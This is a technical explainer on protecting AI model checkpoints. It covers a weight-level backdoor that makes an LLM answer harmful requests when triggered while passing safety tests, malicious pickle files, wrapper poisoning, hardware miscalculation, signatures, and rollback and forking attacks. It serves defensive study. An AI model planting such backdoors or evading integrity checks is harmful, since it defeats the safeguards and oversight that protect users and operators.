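The researchers then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights released in August 2026. They changed only the weights that convert and gate the retrieved values, about 33 million or 0.019% of the model, and left the memory table unchanged. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They made one altered version for each of two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested it on requests not used in training. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer.

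| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model complied with one HarmBench request and the original with two, so the altered model would have looked no worse on a safety test. On 100 factual questions, the AdvBench version answered 84 correctly and the original 87. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a general knowledge test wouldn't have helped much in detecting the change either.

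The attack failed on about half the HarmBench requests, and the samples were small, with standard errors of 4.7 and 6.8 percentage points. The researchers also wrapped every request in text designed to coax the model into complying, so the results show what the trigger adds to that text. In a further test, they attached a memory component to an older DeepSeek model, which then gave harmful answers 79.5% of the time with the trigger. It also gave them 23.9% of the time without the trigger, which a safety test would be more likely to detect.

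Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim loads the altered file. They suggest this might happen through, for example, a compromised model registry, a malicious download mirror or a hijacked pipeline that converts models to other formats. They argue that companies may guard separately stored memory tables less strictly than the main weights, because companies expect to update the tables often. This is plausible, but the researchers did not survey companies to check. They also built a verifier that rejects the altered Qwen files if the publisher has signed a list of the genuine ones.

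An incomplete rollback can make recovery fail. If the invoice company stored the memory component separately and restored only the main weights, the backdoor would still be there.

### Files that run code when loaded

Opening a malicious model file can also give an attacker control of the computer, even if all the weights are correct. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle can store almost any Python object, which is convenient for a checkpoint that includes the optimiser state, the position in the data and settings.

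A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and some of them tell Python to import a named function and call it with given arguments. These calls normally recreate objects such as arrays or dates, but a malicious file can name a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is loading, before anyone can test the model, and with the permissions of the program that opened the file.

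An altered checkpoint is riskier during recovery, when staff may be loading old files in a hurry on machines that can reach the training data and the backup store. Restoration drills also have to load the file, so they should run on a machine with no useful credentials and no network connection.

PyTorch's `weights_only` option accepts only a limited set of object types and functions when loading a file. In April 2025, PyTorch published a security advisory, CVE-2025-32434, about a flaw that let a malicious file run code even when developers had taken the recommended precaution of switching this option on. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The advisory shows that such an attack was possible but isn't evidence that anyone carried one out.

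Safetensors, a format developed by the AI company Hugging Face, gives an attacker no way to request that code be run when a file is loaded. The file first lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of numbers, then stores the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions to call functions, so the loader only has to read data, although a bug in the loader could still cause problems.

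Safetensors doesn't show whether the numbers in a file have been altered. The altered Qwen model was in GGUF, another format that holds numbers and descriptions instead of Python objects. When Fogel and colleagues compared it with the original, they found six changed arrays, no added or missing ones, and identical descriptions. A scanner looking for malicious code would not have detected the changes.

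Safetensors also protects only the files saved in that format. A developer may save the weights in safetensors but the optimiser state in pickle, and some models work only if the user runs the Python code that comes with them. The invoice company would need to check every file that its restore procedure opens.

### Hardware that miscalculates

According to Meta (2025), the hardware errors that cause silent data corruption often come from silicon defects and can go unnoticed for a long time. Meta attributed six interruptions during the 54-day Llama 3 run to such errors. The run must have had more than 400 interruptions in total, so six is a small share, but it includes only the cases that somebody identified.

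Error-correcting memory offers limited protection. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that the usual kind corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but may miss three or more and does not cover arithmetic. The AI company Adept had to search for a miscalculating machine while its memory error counters looked normal, and wondered whether the same fault had affected earlier runs. In a similar case at Poolside, one machine caused wildly abnormal gradients (the changes that training calculates for each weight). Poolside found traces of the problem in earlier runs that had used the same machine, where the symptoms had been too subtle to reveal the fault.

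The damage a wrong bit does depends on its position. Computers store a number such as 0.001 in a form of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. According to Xia and colleagues, changing exponent bit j from 0 to 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for training, multiplies the number by 2^(2^j). Changing the lowest bit (j = 0) therefore doubles the number, while changing the highest (j = 7) multiplies it by 2^128, which turns 0.001 into about 3.4 × 10^35. An error in the digits changes the number by less than a factor of two. This fits the results of Altenbernd and colleagues, who flipped bits while training a model with 60 million weights and found that only errors in the exponent measurably affected its final performance.

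*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* used 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for miscalculating. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both. Healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

In individual calculations, some machines produced values that were off by a factor of more than 100, while three of the 15 made no errors in that test. The errors were smaller over a whole training step, with the gradient on the worst machine off by at most 5.1% of its size. During pre-training, the loss on every faulty machine was almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, even as the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps and then began to drift quickly.

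Drift isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models from faulty machines scored about as well as the healthy machine's model, and their answers differed from its answers no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. On one question set, however, the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, while one faulty machine's model scored zero because its loss had spiked near the end of training. Loss also spiked midway through training on two other machines, but their models recovered to about 90%. The machine whose model scored zero gave normal results on other question sets, so testing it on a different task might not have revealed the fault.

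*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* used only one machine per run and kept its pre-training runs short. Corruption may do more damage in larger runs. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study that also used faulty hardware, found that invalid values appeared when training larger models. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that permanent processor faults can harm what a model learns without visibly affecting its training error.

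### Why a saved fault returns at every restart

Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so an error introduced at step 1,000 carries into every later step and into a checkpoint saved at step 1,200. Replacing the faulty machine that caused the error prevents new ones, but restarting from the step 1,200 checkpoint restores the old one. To remove it, engineers need to restart from a checkpoint saved before step 1,000.

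The other replicas do not provide a clean copy, because the machines constantly exchange results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) notes that this exchange spreads errors. With 128 replicas, averaging divides one replica's error by 128 and passes the result to all of them. This makes a 5% error negligible, but an error of 10^35 is still about 10^33. Since every replica receives the same average, their weights remain identical, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Comparison does catch errors that affect a single replica after the averaging.

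The optimiser state can preserve an error too. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient, v, and divides the weight's updates by the square root of v. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, each step calculates

v_new = 0.999 × v_old + 0.001 × gradient².

If one faulty gradient is a million times its usual size and nothing caps it, its square is 10^12 times the usual value. This raises v, the running average of squared gradients, to about a billion times normal, and later updates to that weight shrink by a factor of about 32,000. The excess in v falls by 0.1% per step, so v takes around 20,000 steps to return to roughly its usual level. Restarting from any full checkpoint saved in that time would restore the distorted average and leave the weight nearly frozen.

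*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open-source language models, describes a fault that repeated on restart. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The monitoring software resumed training from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but the spike recurred until the engineers returned to step 196,000. The run then passed the same point normally, and four later restarts from the newly saved step 199,500 also succeeded. Ordinary training instability could have caused the spike, so it is evidence about restarts and not about faulty hardware. In 40 cases the team went back further than the latest checkpoint, by as much as 4,217 steps. The team deliberately lets the software repeat a failing restart, because repeated failure at the same step alerts an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

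An error takes much less work to correct if it is caught immediately. Altenbernd and colleagues showed that recalculating the latest step can remove most of the harm if the software notices the error before training moves on. Xia and colleagues' method calculates the most vulnerable part of the model twice and monitors the rest, which slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. On a 54-day run, that would add about one to four days.

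An integrity check on the saved file cannot reveal a miscalculation, so *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) proposes testing the calculation itself. Between training steps, machines that should give identical results repeat a small piece of the work from the same inputs, and the software treats a machine as suspect if its result differs from the majority's. Wang estimates that this takes about 0.3% of training time in a typical configuration.

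The results also determine which checkpoints are fit for recovery. For models whose calculations vary with the input, SCOUT rotates through a list of tests and saves a candidate checkpoint after each full round. It approves the candidate only if the next round also finds no errors, because a fault could have begun after the relevant test in the first round. With 50 tests, one every 20 steps, a round takes 1,000 steps, so the newest approved checkpoint is between 1,000 and 2,000 steps old. The tests can still miss a fault that appears only with certain inputs, because they cover only samples of the work, and the majority result is right only if most of the machines are healthy.

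## How hashes and signatures protect checkpoints, and what they miss

When the invoice company takes Wednesday's model out of storage, it needs to know that nobody has changed the model since the release team approved it. Testing the model's answers can miss a backdoor, but hashes and digital signatures check the stored files directly.

### Hashes and the manifest

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the company keeps the hash of a 13 GB file somewhere safe, it can detect any change by hashing the file again and comparing the two values.

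A release usually consists of several files, so the developer lists them in a manifest with the release's version and each file's hash. Suppose release 12 of the invoice model has three weight files and a configuration file that sets the amount above which a person must approve a payment. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| File in release 12 | Hash in the manifest |
|---|---|
| weights-1 | 3fa81c |
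| weights-2 | b2907e |
| weights-3 | 61d4f5 |
| config | e8035a |

The developer signs the manifest. Before the model loads, a program called a verifier checks the signature and confirms that this is the version the operator asked for. It then checks that the files in the folder are the ones listed in the manifest, hashes each file, and compares the result with the hash recorded there. The model loads only if everything matches.

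| What happened in storage | What the verifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four files, with the right hashes | Loads |
| Someone edited weights-2 | Its hash is 94c6d0 instead of b2907e | Rejected |
| Someone raised the approval limit in config | Its hash is 17ab3f instead of e8035a | Rejected |
| weights-3 disappeared | The manifest lists a file that isn't there | Rejected |
| Someone added a Python script | The folder holds a file that isn't in the manifest | Rejected |
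| Someone edited weights-2 and put its new hash in the manifest | The hashes match, but the signature is invalid | Rejected |

An added file can be dangerous because loading some models runs Python code from their folder. A missing file can be just as dangerous, because if the configuration file were gone, the program might use a default approval limit without warning.

The verifier that Fogel and colleagues built works this way. On the full Qwen model, it accepted the original files and identified which arrays the attack had changed in the altered files. Hashing only the large memory table would have missed the attack, because the attack didn't change the table. If a developer distributes the memory component separately, the manifest also has to specify which version of the main model the component belongs to. Otherwise, someone could combine two genuine parts that the developer never tested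 together.

### Signing the manifest

In public-key signing, the developer creates signatures with a private key, and everyone else can check them with the matching public key. The verifier must get the public key from a source the attacker cannot change. If the invoice company stored the public key next to the backups, an attacker could replace the model, the manifest and the key together.

Dhekne (2026) shows in *Modelstamp* why a hash is not enough without a signature. Modelstamp is a small Python tool that saves a manifest beside a model and checks it before loading. It can also protect the manifest with a secret key shared by the people saving and loading the model. Dhekne tried eight changes.

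| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered the model but not the manifest | Rejected |
| Altered the hash in an unsigned manifest but not the model | Rejected |
| Replaced the model and its unsigned manifest together | Accepted |
| Altered the description of the model in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Replaced a signed model and manifest with unsigned ones | Rejected |
| Signed the replacement with a key the verifier didn't trust | Rejected |
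| Signed the replacement with the shared secret key | Accepted |
| Put back an older signed model and its manifest | Accepted |

Dhekne predicted all eight results from the design, so the results confirm that the tool works as intended but don't measure how often it would stop real attacks. The fifth result also depends on the verifier requiring a signature. If it only warned about a missing one, an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

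The seventh result is a weakness of shared keys, which let every machine that can check a release also forge one. An attacker who took over the invoice company's restore server could therefore sign a harmful model. With public-key signing, that server would hold only the public key, which cannot create signatures. Neither method stops an attacker from replaying an old release, as in the last row, because its signature is genuine.

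### Sigstore and the public log

Someone who steals a long-lived signing key can use it for years. Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, avoids this by linking each signature to an identity. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that Sigstore combines an ordinary account login with certificates and a public log of signatures. A release engineer signs in with a work account and receives a certificate that links the account to a new signing key. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes, and the software can discard the key after use. The verifier checks that the right account signed the release and that the log contains the signature.

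The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot quietly change or remove old ones. If a thief uses a stolen account to sign a harmful model in the invoice company's name, the log doesn't block the signature, but the company can find it if it monitors the log.

A public log also shows who signed something and when, even though it doesn't contain the weights, so a developer with an unannounced model may prefer a private log. The people and programs that sign releases should not be able to alter that private log, since anyone who can rewrite it can hide a false signature.

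### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about a file. Gan and Ghodsi describe Sigstore's version as having three layers. The innermost layer lists the files and their hashes, the middle one adds the signature, and the outermost adds the certificate or public key needed to check it.

The statement can also record how the developer produced the file. For release 12, it might list the hashes of the starting model and the training data, the version of the training code, the machines used and the test results. If the company later discovers that a batch of training invoices was false, it can search these statements for every model that was trained on that batch or built from a model that was. Without these records, it would have to rely on people's memories and old notes.

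Several organisations may contribute to one model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, list data providers, the original developer, companies that fine-tune or compress the model, and the operator that runs it. Each can sign a statement about its own work, because a single signature at the end would not show who made which change.

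Hashing each layer of a model separately makes some of these claims easy to check. If a contractor says it retrained only the last two layers, the company can compare the other layers' hashes with those of the original model. Gan and Ghodsi's software, Sentry, can produce such hashes.

Training data is harder to check because training programs shuffle it. An ordinary hash depends on the order of the data, so a shuffled copy wouldn't match. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which hashes each example and adds the results. For two sets of examples A and B with nothing in common,

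hash(A and B together) = hash(A) + hash(B).

Sentry can check the examples as they arrive, since the order of addition doesn't affect the total. But it has the complete total only after reading the whole dataset, so the model may already have trained on false data by the time the check fails. Any checkpoint saved during that pass would then be suspect.

A signed attestation can also be false, because the signature shows which account made the claim, not whether the claim is true. An engineer who writes attestations by hand can leave out a dataset or invent a test score. It is safer to have the training system write the attestation under an account the engineer cannot use, although someone who controls that system can still falsify the attestation.

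### How long checking takes

A verifier has to read every byte of a release, so verification takes longer for larger models. Dhekne timed Modelstamp on synthetic files of three sizes, using Python 3.12 on a Linux machine, and took the median of three runs. The times in the last two rows of the table are estimates for sizes mentioned earlier, based on the measured speed of about 307 MiB per second.

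| Size | Time to check |
|---|---|
| 10 MiB | 0.032 seconds |
| 100 MiB | 0.326 seconds |
| 1 GiB | 3.334 seconds |
| 13 GB (weights of a 7-billion-weight model) | About 40 seconds, estimated |
| 5.7 TB (full checkpoint of a 405-billion-weight model) | About 4.9 hours, estimated |

Dhekne ran the check once before timing it, so the files were probably already in memory. The check would take longer during a restore from slow storage, but it would still add only a minute or so to the invoice company's recovery, which may take a day.

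Checking the largest checkpoint would take nearly five hours, which is longer than the average time between failures in the Llama 3 run, so repeating the check after each failure would leave no time for training. Dividing the files among 100 machines would cut the check to about three minutes, if the storage could supply the data that fast.

Dividing the work of hashing a single file requires a different method, because SHA-256 normally processes a file from start to finish, and each step needs the result of the one before. A Merkle tree splits the file into blocks, hashes them separately, and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. With Gan and Ghodsi's default block of 8,192 bytes, a 1 GiB file has 131,072 blocks and 17 rounds of pairing. A graphics processor (GPU) can hash thousands of blocks at once. If one block changes, the software needs to recalculate only that block's hash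 and the 17 above it. The final value differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the developer and the verifier must agree on the method.

Gan and Ghodsi's fastest version, running on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, hashed models 11 to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. The models had 60 million to 1.6 billion weights, and the baseline took up to 26 seconds to hash the largest. The 269-fold speedup was with SHA-3, another hash function. With SHA-256, the speedup on that GPU was at most about 30-fold, because many CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The baseline also hashed each model sequentially, so some of the speedup probably comes from dividing up the work and would be possible without a GPU.

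Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs say that an ordinary processor may need several minutes to check a 100 GB model, which agrees with Dhekne's measurements, which imply about five minutes. Spoczynski and Melara also claim that their GPU design can check model data in less than a millisecond per gigabyte. This is hard to believe, because they give the memory speed of a GPU as a terabyte per second or more, and at one terabyte per second just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond. The claim comes from the paper's introduction and is better treated as a goal than as a test result.

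### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files in the manifest. Many developers sign the weights but not the small text files and scripts around them, which also affect what users see. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack in which someone republishes a genuine model with an altered wrapper and settings file. The wrapper is the program that prepares the model's input and edits its output. The altered wrapper changes the output only if it finds matching values in the settings file, so someone who inspects just one of the two files may see nothing suspicious.

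At the invoice company, the model might correctly answer that a clerk should query an invoice, but the wrapper could change that answer to an approval. The weights would still pass every integrity check, and restoring an earlier copy of them would not remove the fault.

Arif and colleagues tested 15 language and vision-language models, mostly using a harmless visible banner as the change. On the five models in their main test, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when a signature covered the model but not the wrapper and settings. Checking the weights cannot stop a wrapper from running, so the drop is not evidence of partial protection. They attribute such differences to how outputs were displayed and processed, and found that the hidden condition worked every time.

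Ordinary tests of the model would not have revealed much. In one test, its accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative fell from 91.3% to 90.8%.

Signing the whole release, including the wrapper and settings, prevents this attack. Arif and colleagues say it does so "by construction", meaning that the protection follows from how signatures work. But the verifier must require the original developer's signature, because the attacker can sign the altered release with their own key and produce a valid signature.

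The researchers also propose a filter that compares the running wrapper with an approved version. It ignores comments and extra spaces so that harmless formatting changes don't block the program. Ignoring spaces is risky in Python, where the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions a condition controls. The paper's method removes those spaces before hashing, so it could miss a change that makes a payment check apply to fewer invoices. Hashing the exact file avoids the problem, but the developer then has to sign it again after every edit.

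A model's behavior also depends on software and hardware outside the release. If a rollback puts a year-old model on a server with newer libraries, the model may fail or behave differently even though its files are intact. Modelstamp records the versions of Python and a fixed list of machine-learning libraries when it saves a model, and compares them with the installed versions before loading it. It doesn't record GPU drivers or hardware. In 14 tests, Dhekne found that Modelstamp reported the relevant library changes and ignored unrelated ones. By default it refuses to load an altered file but only warns about a changed library, because many library updates are harmless.

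### Stolen keys and models that were harmful when signed

A valid signature shows that someone used the right key or account. If the invoice company signs a backdoored model, the verifier will accept it every time and will reject a repaired version until someone signs it. Fogel and colleagues state that their own verifier cannot detect a model that was malicious when the developer signed it, or one from an attacker who controls the signing system or the software that builds the release.

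An attacker may not need to steal the signing key. Many companies have an automated system that signs whatever the release process produces, so anyone who can put a file into that process can get a genuine signature for it. An AI agent with permission to start a release can do the same. The approval step before signing therefore needs to be as isolated as the key, and it can require a second person, as with deletions.

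A stolen key also complicates recovery. Suppose the company signed releases 1 to 12 with one key, which a thief then copied. If the company tells its verifiers to reject the key, they will reject all 12 releases, and it will have no approved model to return to. If they keep accepting the key, they will also accept anything the thief signs.

A log solves this if it recorded each signature when the company made it. The verifiers can accept signatures logged before 10 June and reject later ones. They must use the log's date, because the thief can write any date in a manifest. If the company doesn't know when the theft happened, it can compare the old releases with a list of hashes kept offline and use a new key to sign the ones that match.

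### Changes after the check

If an attacker replaces a file after the verifier checks it but before the program loads it, the program loads a model that nobody has checked. Spoczynski and Melara warn about this gap between checking and loading, particularly when one processor checks the model and then sends it to another. The company can close much of the gap by copying the release to a folder where only the verifier can write, then checking and loading that copy.

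Sentry narrows the gap further by hashing the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. But this check happens too late to stop a malicious pickle file from running its code. Sentry's model hash also covers only the weights, not the configuration file or wrapper. The invoice company would still need to check the files on disk before loading them.

The original signature does not cover changes made to the model once it is running. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the attacker tampers with the model before it reaches GPU memory, so their design does not address attacks like the bit flips described earlier. Fogel and colleagues point out that an attacker might also alter the memory tables, which some servers keep in ordinary computer memory while the model runs, although the researchers did not try this. The company could hash the running weights again every hour, for example, but a change could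 still affect an hour of payments. An attacker who controls the whole machine could also make the verifier report that the weights are unchanged.

Special hardware may eventually help with this last problem. Some Intel processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and produce a signed statement of what is running there. Spoczynski and Melara want to extend this protection to the GPU, so that the check and the model both run in protected memory. They say that faster hashing is possible now, but that the hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking in their design depend on future Intel technology.

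### Retraining and retesting a checkpoint

A signature can confirm that release 12 is the file the company approved, but someone has to examine how the file was made or how it behaves to find out whether the company should have approved it.

One way is to repeat the training from the recorded data, code and settings. If the training is exactly repeatable, as it was on the healthy machines described earlier, a mismatch could reveal that someone edited the weights before signing or that a processor miscalculated. However, many training systems use random choices and calculations that vary with the hardware. Unless the developer controls these, two runs can produce different weights without any tampering or error.

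Repeating a large run is also extremely expensive, but a company can repeat parts of it for less. Suppose a run saved 100 checkpoints, and the company picks 10 at random and repeats the training between each one and the checkpoint before it. If just one of the 100 stretches went wrong, the company has a 10% chance of catching it. To be certain of catching it, the company would have to repeat the entire run.

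Repeating the training run doesn't expose poisoned data, because the second run learns the same harmful behaviour as the first. Testing the model's behaviour might reveal the harm, whatever its cause, but only if the tests include the inputs that trigger it. The table compares the three checks.

| Problem | Signature check | Repeating the training | Testing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the weights after signing | Detects it | Detects it | May detect it |
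| Someone edited the weights before signing | Misses it | Detects it | May detect it |
| A processor miscalculated during training | Misses it | Detects it if the second run uses healthy machines | May detect it |
| The training data was poisoned | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it |
| A library on the server changed | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it |

In the third column, "Detects it" applies when the training is exactly repeatable and the company repeats the affected part from a sound starting point.

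For most restores, the invoice company could check the signature, then run a fixed set of invoices through the model and compare its answers with those recorded at release. If the signature is valid but the answers differ, the cause may be something the signature doesn't cover, such as a library, a GPU or an unsigned wrapper. If both checks pass, the model could still contain a backdoor or a fault that was there when the company recorded those answers.

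## Restoring a genuine but outdated version

A genuine old release still passes its signature check after the developer finds a flaw in it, because its files haven't changed. Suppose version 7 of the invoice company's release had a flaw in the filter meant to catch instructions hidden in invoices, and version 8 fixed it. An attacker who can write to the model store can restore version 7 and then send an invoice that exploits the flaw, without forging anything.

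To check freshness, the verifier also needs a record of which version the company currently approves. Most of the difficulty lies in preventing the attacker from rolling back that record too.

An agent's saved state has the same weakness. Parno, Lorch and colleagues (2011), in *Memoir*, point out that an old snapshot can be internally consistent and cryptographically sound. Restoring one might still undo a password change. At the invoice company, it might bring back a spending limit the company has since lowered, or an approval the agent has already used.

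### Old versions, withheld updates and conflicting versions

The Update Framework is a design for distributing software updates securely. Its *Security* page distinguishes several attacks that all use genuine files. The table applies three of them to the invoice company and adds a fourth, forking, from research on protected computing.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
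| Rollback | Gives a server version 7 after it has run version 8 | The server's record that it has already run version 8 |
| Freeze | Keeps giving a server version 7 and hides the release of version 8 | An expiry date on the statement that version 7 is current |
| Forking, or split view | Gives the payment server version 7 and the auditor version 8 | A comparison between the payment server and the auditor |
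| Mix-and-match | Combines the model from version 8 with the filter from version 7 | A signed manifest covering the whole release |

In a freeze, the server never receives anything older than what it already has, so tracking past versions doesn't help. Forking is even harder to notice from one machine, because everything that machine receives may be consistent. Forking can also look like a normal gradual release, in which some users get the new version before others. So the company needs a record of which version each server should be running.

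An attacker can also fork a running program by starting several copies from the same saved state and giving each one different inputs (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022, *Narrator*). If the invoice agent is allowed to spend £10,000 a day and keeps its running total in that state, two copies could spend £20,000 between them.

### Version numbers and expiry dates

The simplest defence against rollback is a version number that only goes up. The signed manifest contains the number, and each server stores the highest one it has accepted and rejects any manifest with a lower one. IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft standard for updating devices, requires such a number and allows it to be a timestamp.

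The check is easy to describe, but developers can still get it wrong. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in the Go implementation of The Update Framework that let a remote attacker force clients to install older software because the code did not check for rollback correctly.

An attacker can also misuse version numbers in a fast-forward attack. Suppose someone who has stolen a signing key issues a manifest numbered 4,294,967,295, the largest number the verifier's 32-bit field can hold. Any server that accepts the manifest will then reject version 9 and every later release as outdated. The company would have to replace the key and reset the servers' records by another trusted route.

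The Update Framework counters freeze attacks by putting an expiry date on signed statements about which version is current. The invoice company could publish a signed statement every day that lists version 8 as current and expires after 24 hours. If an attacker blocks new statements, the server will have only an expired one within a day. It can then alert the staff that something is wrong, though it can't identify the new version.

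A shorter expiry limits how long an attacker can hide an update, but makes the company more dependent on its signing service. If that service is down for two days during a recovery, servers that require a current statement will reject every version. The company could let them keep running their installed version, with an alert, but block them from installing any other. An attacker who can set a server's clock back can also make an expired statement look valid.

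Frequent renewal requires a signing key on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. The Update Framework recommends giving such keys very little authority. If such a key can only confirm which release is current, a thief can use it to prolong a freeze but not to sign a new model.

All these rules rely on the server's record of what it has previously received. That record is missing on a newly installed server and out of date on one restored from an old backup. Someone who controls the server's disk can deliberately create either situation.

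### Counters in hardware

A monotonic counter is a stored number that can only increase. If the counter is in a security chip, replacing the server's disk doesn't change it. The server raises the counter whenever it saves a new state and writes the new number into that state. When it restarts, it accepts only a state whose number matches the counter.

This method can fail after an ordinary crash. Suppose the counter goes from 14 to 15 and the machine loses power before saving state 15. The disk holds only state 14, which the server rejects, so the program can never start again. If the program instead saves the state before raising the counter, an attacker can interrupt it between the two steps and try something else from the old state.

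Parno and colleagues solved this by storing a summary of the program's whole history in the chip instead of a count. The summary starts at zero, and each request changes it:

summary_n = Hash(summary_(n−1) followed by request_n).

After the crash, the operator still has snapshot 14 and request 15, because the system saves the request before running it. The protected program hashes the summary in snapshot 14 together with request 15. If the result matches the value in the chip, it is safe to repeat the request and recreate the missing snapshot. If an attacker supplies a different request, the hash doesn't match.

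This works only if the program gives the same result each time, so the program takes its random numbers from a saved seed. That would be hard to achieve for an AI agent whose model runs on GPUs, where calculations can vary from run to run.

Memoir's users have to trust the chip, the protected program and the software that isolates it, and assume that nobody reads the machine's memory by physical means. They don't have to trust the rest of the operating system to keep the state fresh, although an administrator can still shut the service down.

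The chip was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is common in ordinary computers. According to Parno and colleagues, its specification required counters to support only one increase every five seconds, and its small permanent memory could survive about 100,000 writes. These limits are no problem for model releases, since a company releasing one a month would need 1,200 writes in a century. But if the invoice agent handled 10,000 payments a day and wrote to the chip for each one, it would wear out that memory in ten days.

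A second version of Memoir writes to the permanent memory only twice each time the machine starts, but it needs a battery-backed power supply. The basic version added 76 milliseconds to each request, and the second added 17 milliseconds less. At 10,000 payments a day, the basic version would add about 13 minutes of processing, which the invoice company could easily tolerate.

Newer hardware has not made this easier. Niu and colleagues note that Intel dropped the counters it once included in SGX, a processor feature that protects a program from the rest of the machine. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, say that SGX's successor, TDX, and AMD's equivalent have no counters either, so a company has to add a security chip or use a separate counter service. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) calls the existing defences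 against forking largely impractical for similar reasons.

### Counters kept by several machines

In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) had several machines keep track of each other's counters, so that if an attacker rolls back one machine, the others still have the newer value. Matetic and colleagues concluded that an attacker could break the protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. In slides on the system, Matetic (2017) reports that each update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast network, far less time than a security chip needs.

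However, Niu and colleagues later reported a flaw in how a ROTE machine rejoins the group after a restart, which they say allows both rollback and forking. ROTE also relies on a trusted administrator to set up the group, and an administrator who set up two groups could give each a different history.

Narrator, their own system, fixes the restart procedure and replaces the administrator with a blockchain, a public record that many parties maintain together. Each machine registers on it once. If someone tries to set up a second group on the same machine, the software finds the earlier entry and stops. Narrator doesn't use the blockchain for ordinary updates because that would be slow and expensive.

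Narrator uses 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f failures, so five machines can tolerate two. Three of the five must confirm each update. Any later group of three includes at least one machine that confirmed the update, so the group can find the latest value. If three machines fail, the service stops. In tests with five machines on a local network, Narrator handled about 6,000 updates per second, each taking 3 to 8 milliseconds.

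| System | What its users must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memoir | One machine's security chip and isolation software | 76 ms per request, or 59 ms with a battery-backed power supply |
| ROTE | The processors' protection and the administrator who sets up the group | 1–2 ms per update, plus several machines |
| Narrator | The processors' protection and a blockchain with fewer than a third of its committee corrupt | 3–8 ms per update, plus several machines and a blockchain entry for each at set-up |

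The times come from different hardware and workloads, so they don't show that ROTE is faster than Narrator. Niu and colleagues report that Narrator handles 30 times as many updates per second as ROTE. The invoice company's choice would depend more on whom it distrusts than on speed. ROTE's own security claim implies that five machines offer little protection if one administrator can reset them all.

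Other designs store the record elsewhere. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, provides it as a cloud service that keeps working when a minority of its copies fail. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) has a service's clients work together to detect rollback and forking.

### Freshness in AI systems

These are general security systems, and little published work seems to apply them to the weights of deployed AI models. The nearest work is in confidential computing, which uses the kind of protected memory described earlier to keep data and programs secret from the company that owns the machines. Recent NVIDIA GPUs also support it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware detects attempts to put old data back into protected memory. That protection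 doesn't extend to the disk, so if approved software loads an outdated version 7 from storage, the hardware will protect it in memory.

The hardware platform may also be out of date. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service that runs private adapters, which are small sets of weights that specialise a public model. Their strict policy required the platform's trusted components to be up to date, but their cloud platform reported them as out of date. For their experiments, they used a policy that accepted this status and kept the other checks. An operator in the same position may have to choose between accepting an older platform and having no service.

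*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses forking in logs rather than model weights. The system it describes runs a language model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and records every disclosure of a user's data before it happens. A dishonest provider could write the disclosures to one log and show users another, even if both logs run approved software. To prevent this, each log creates its own signing key, and users check that the log they read has the same key as the log the AI service writes to. Recording the disclosures made an agent benchmark take 0.44% longer. A similar check could tie a model server to one list of approved releases, though the researchers did not test that.

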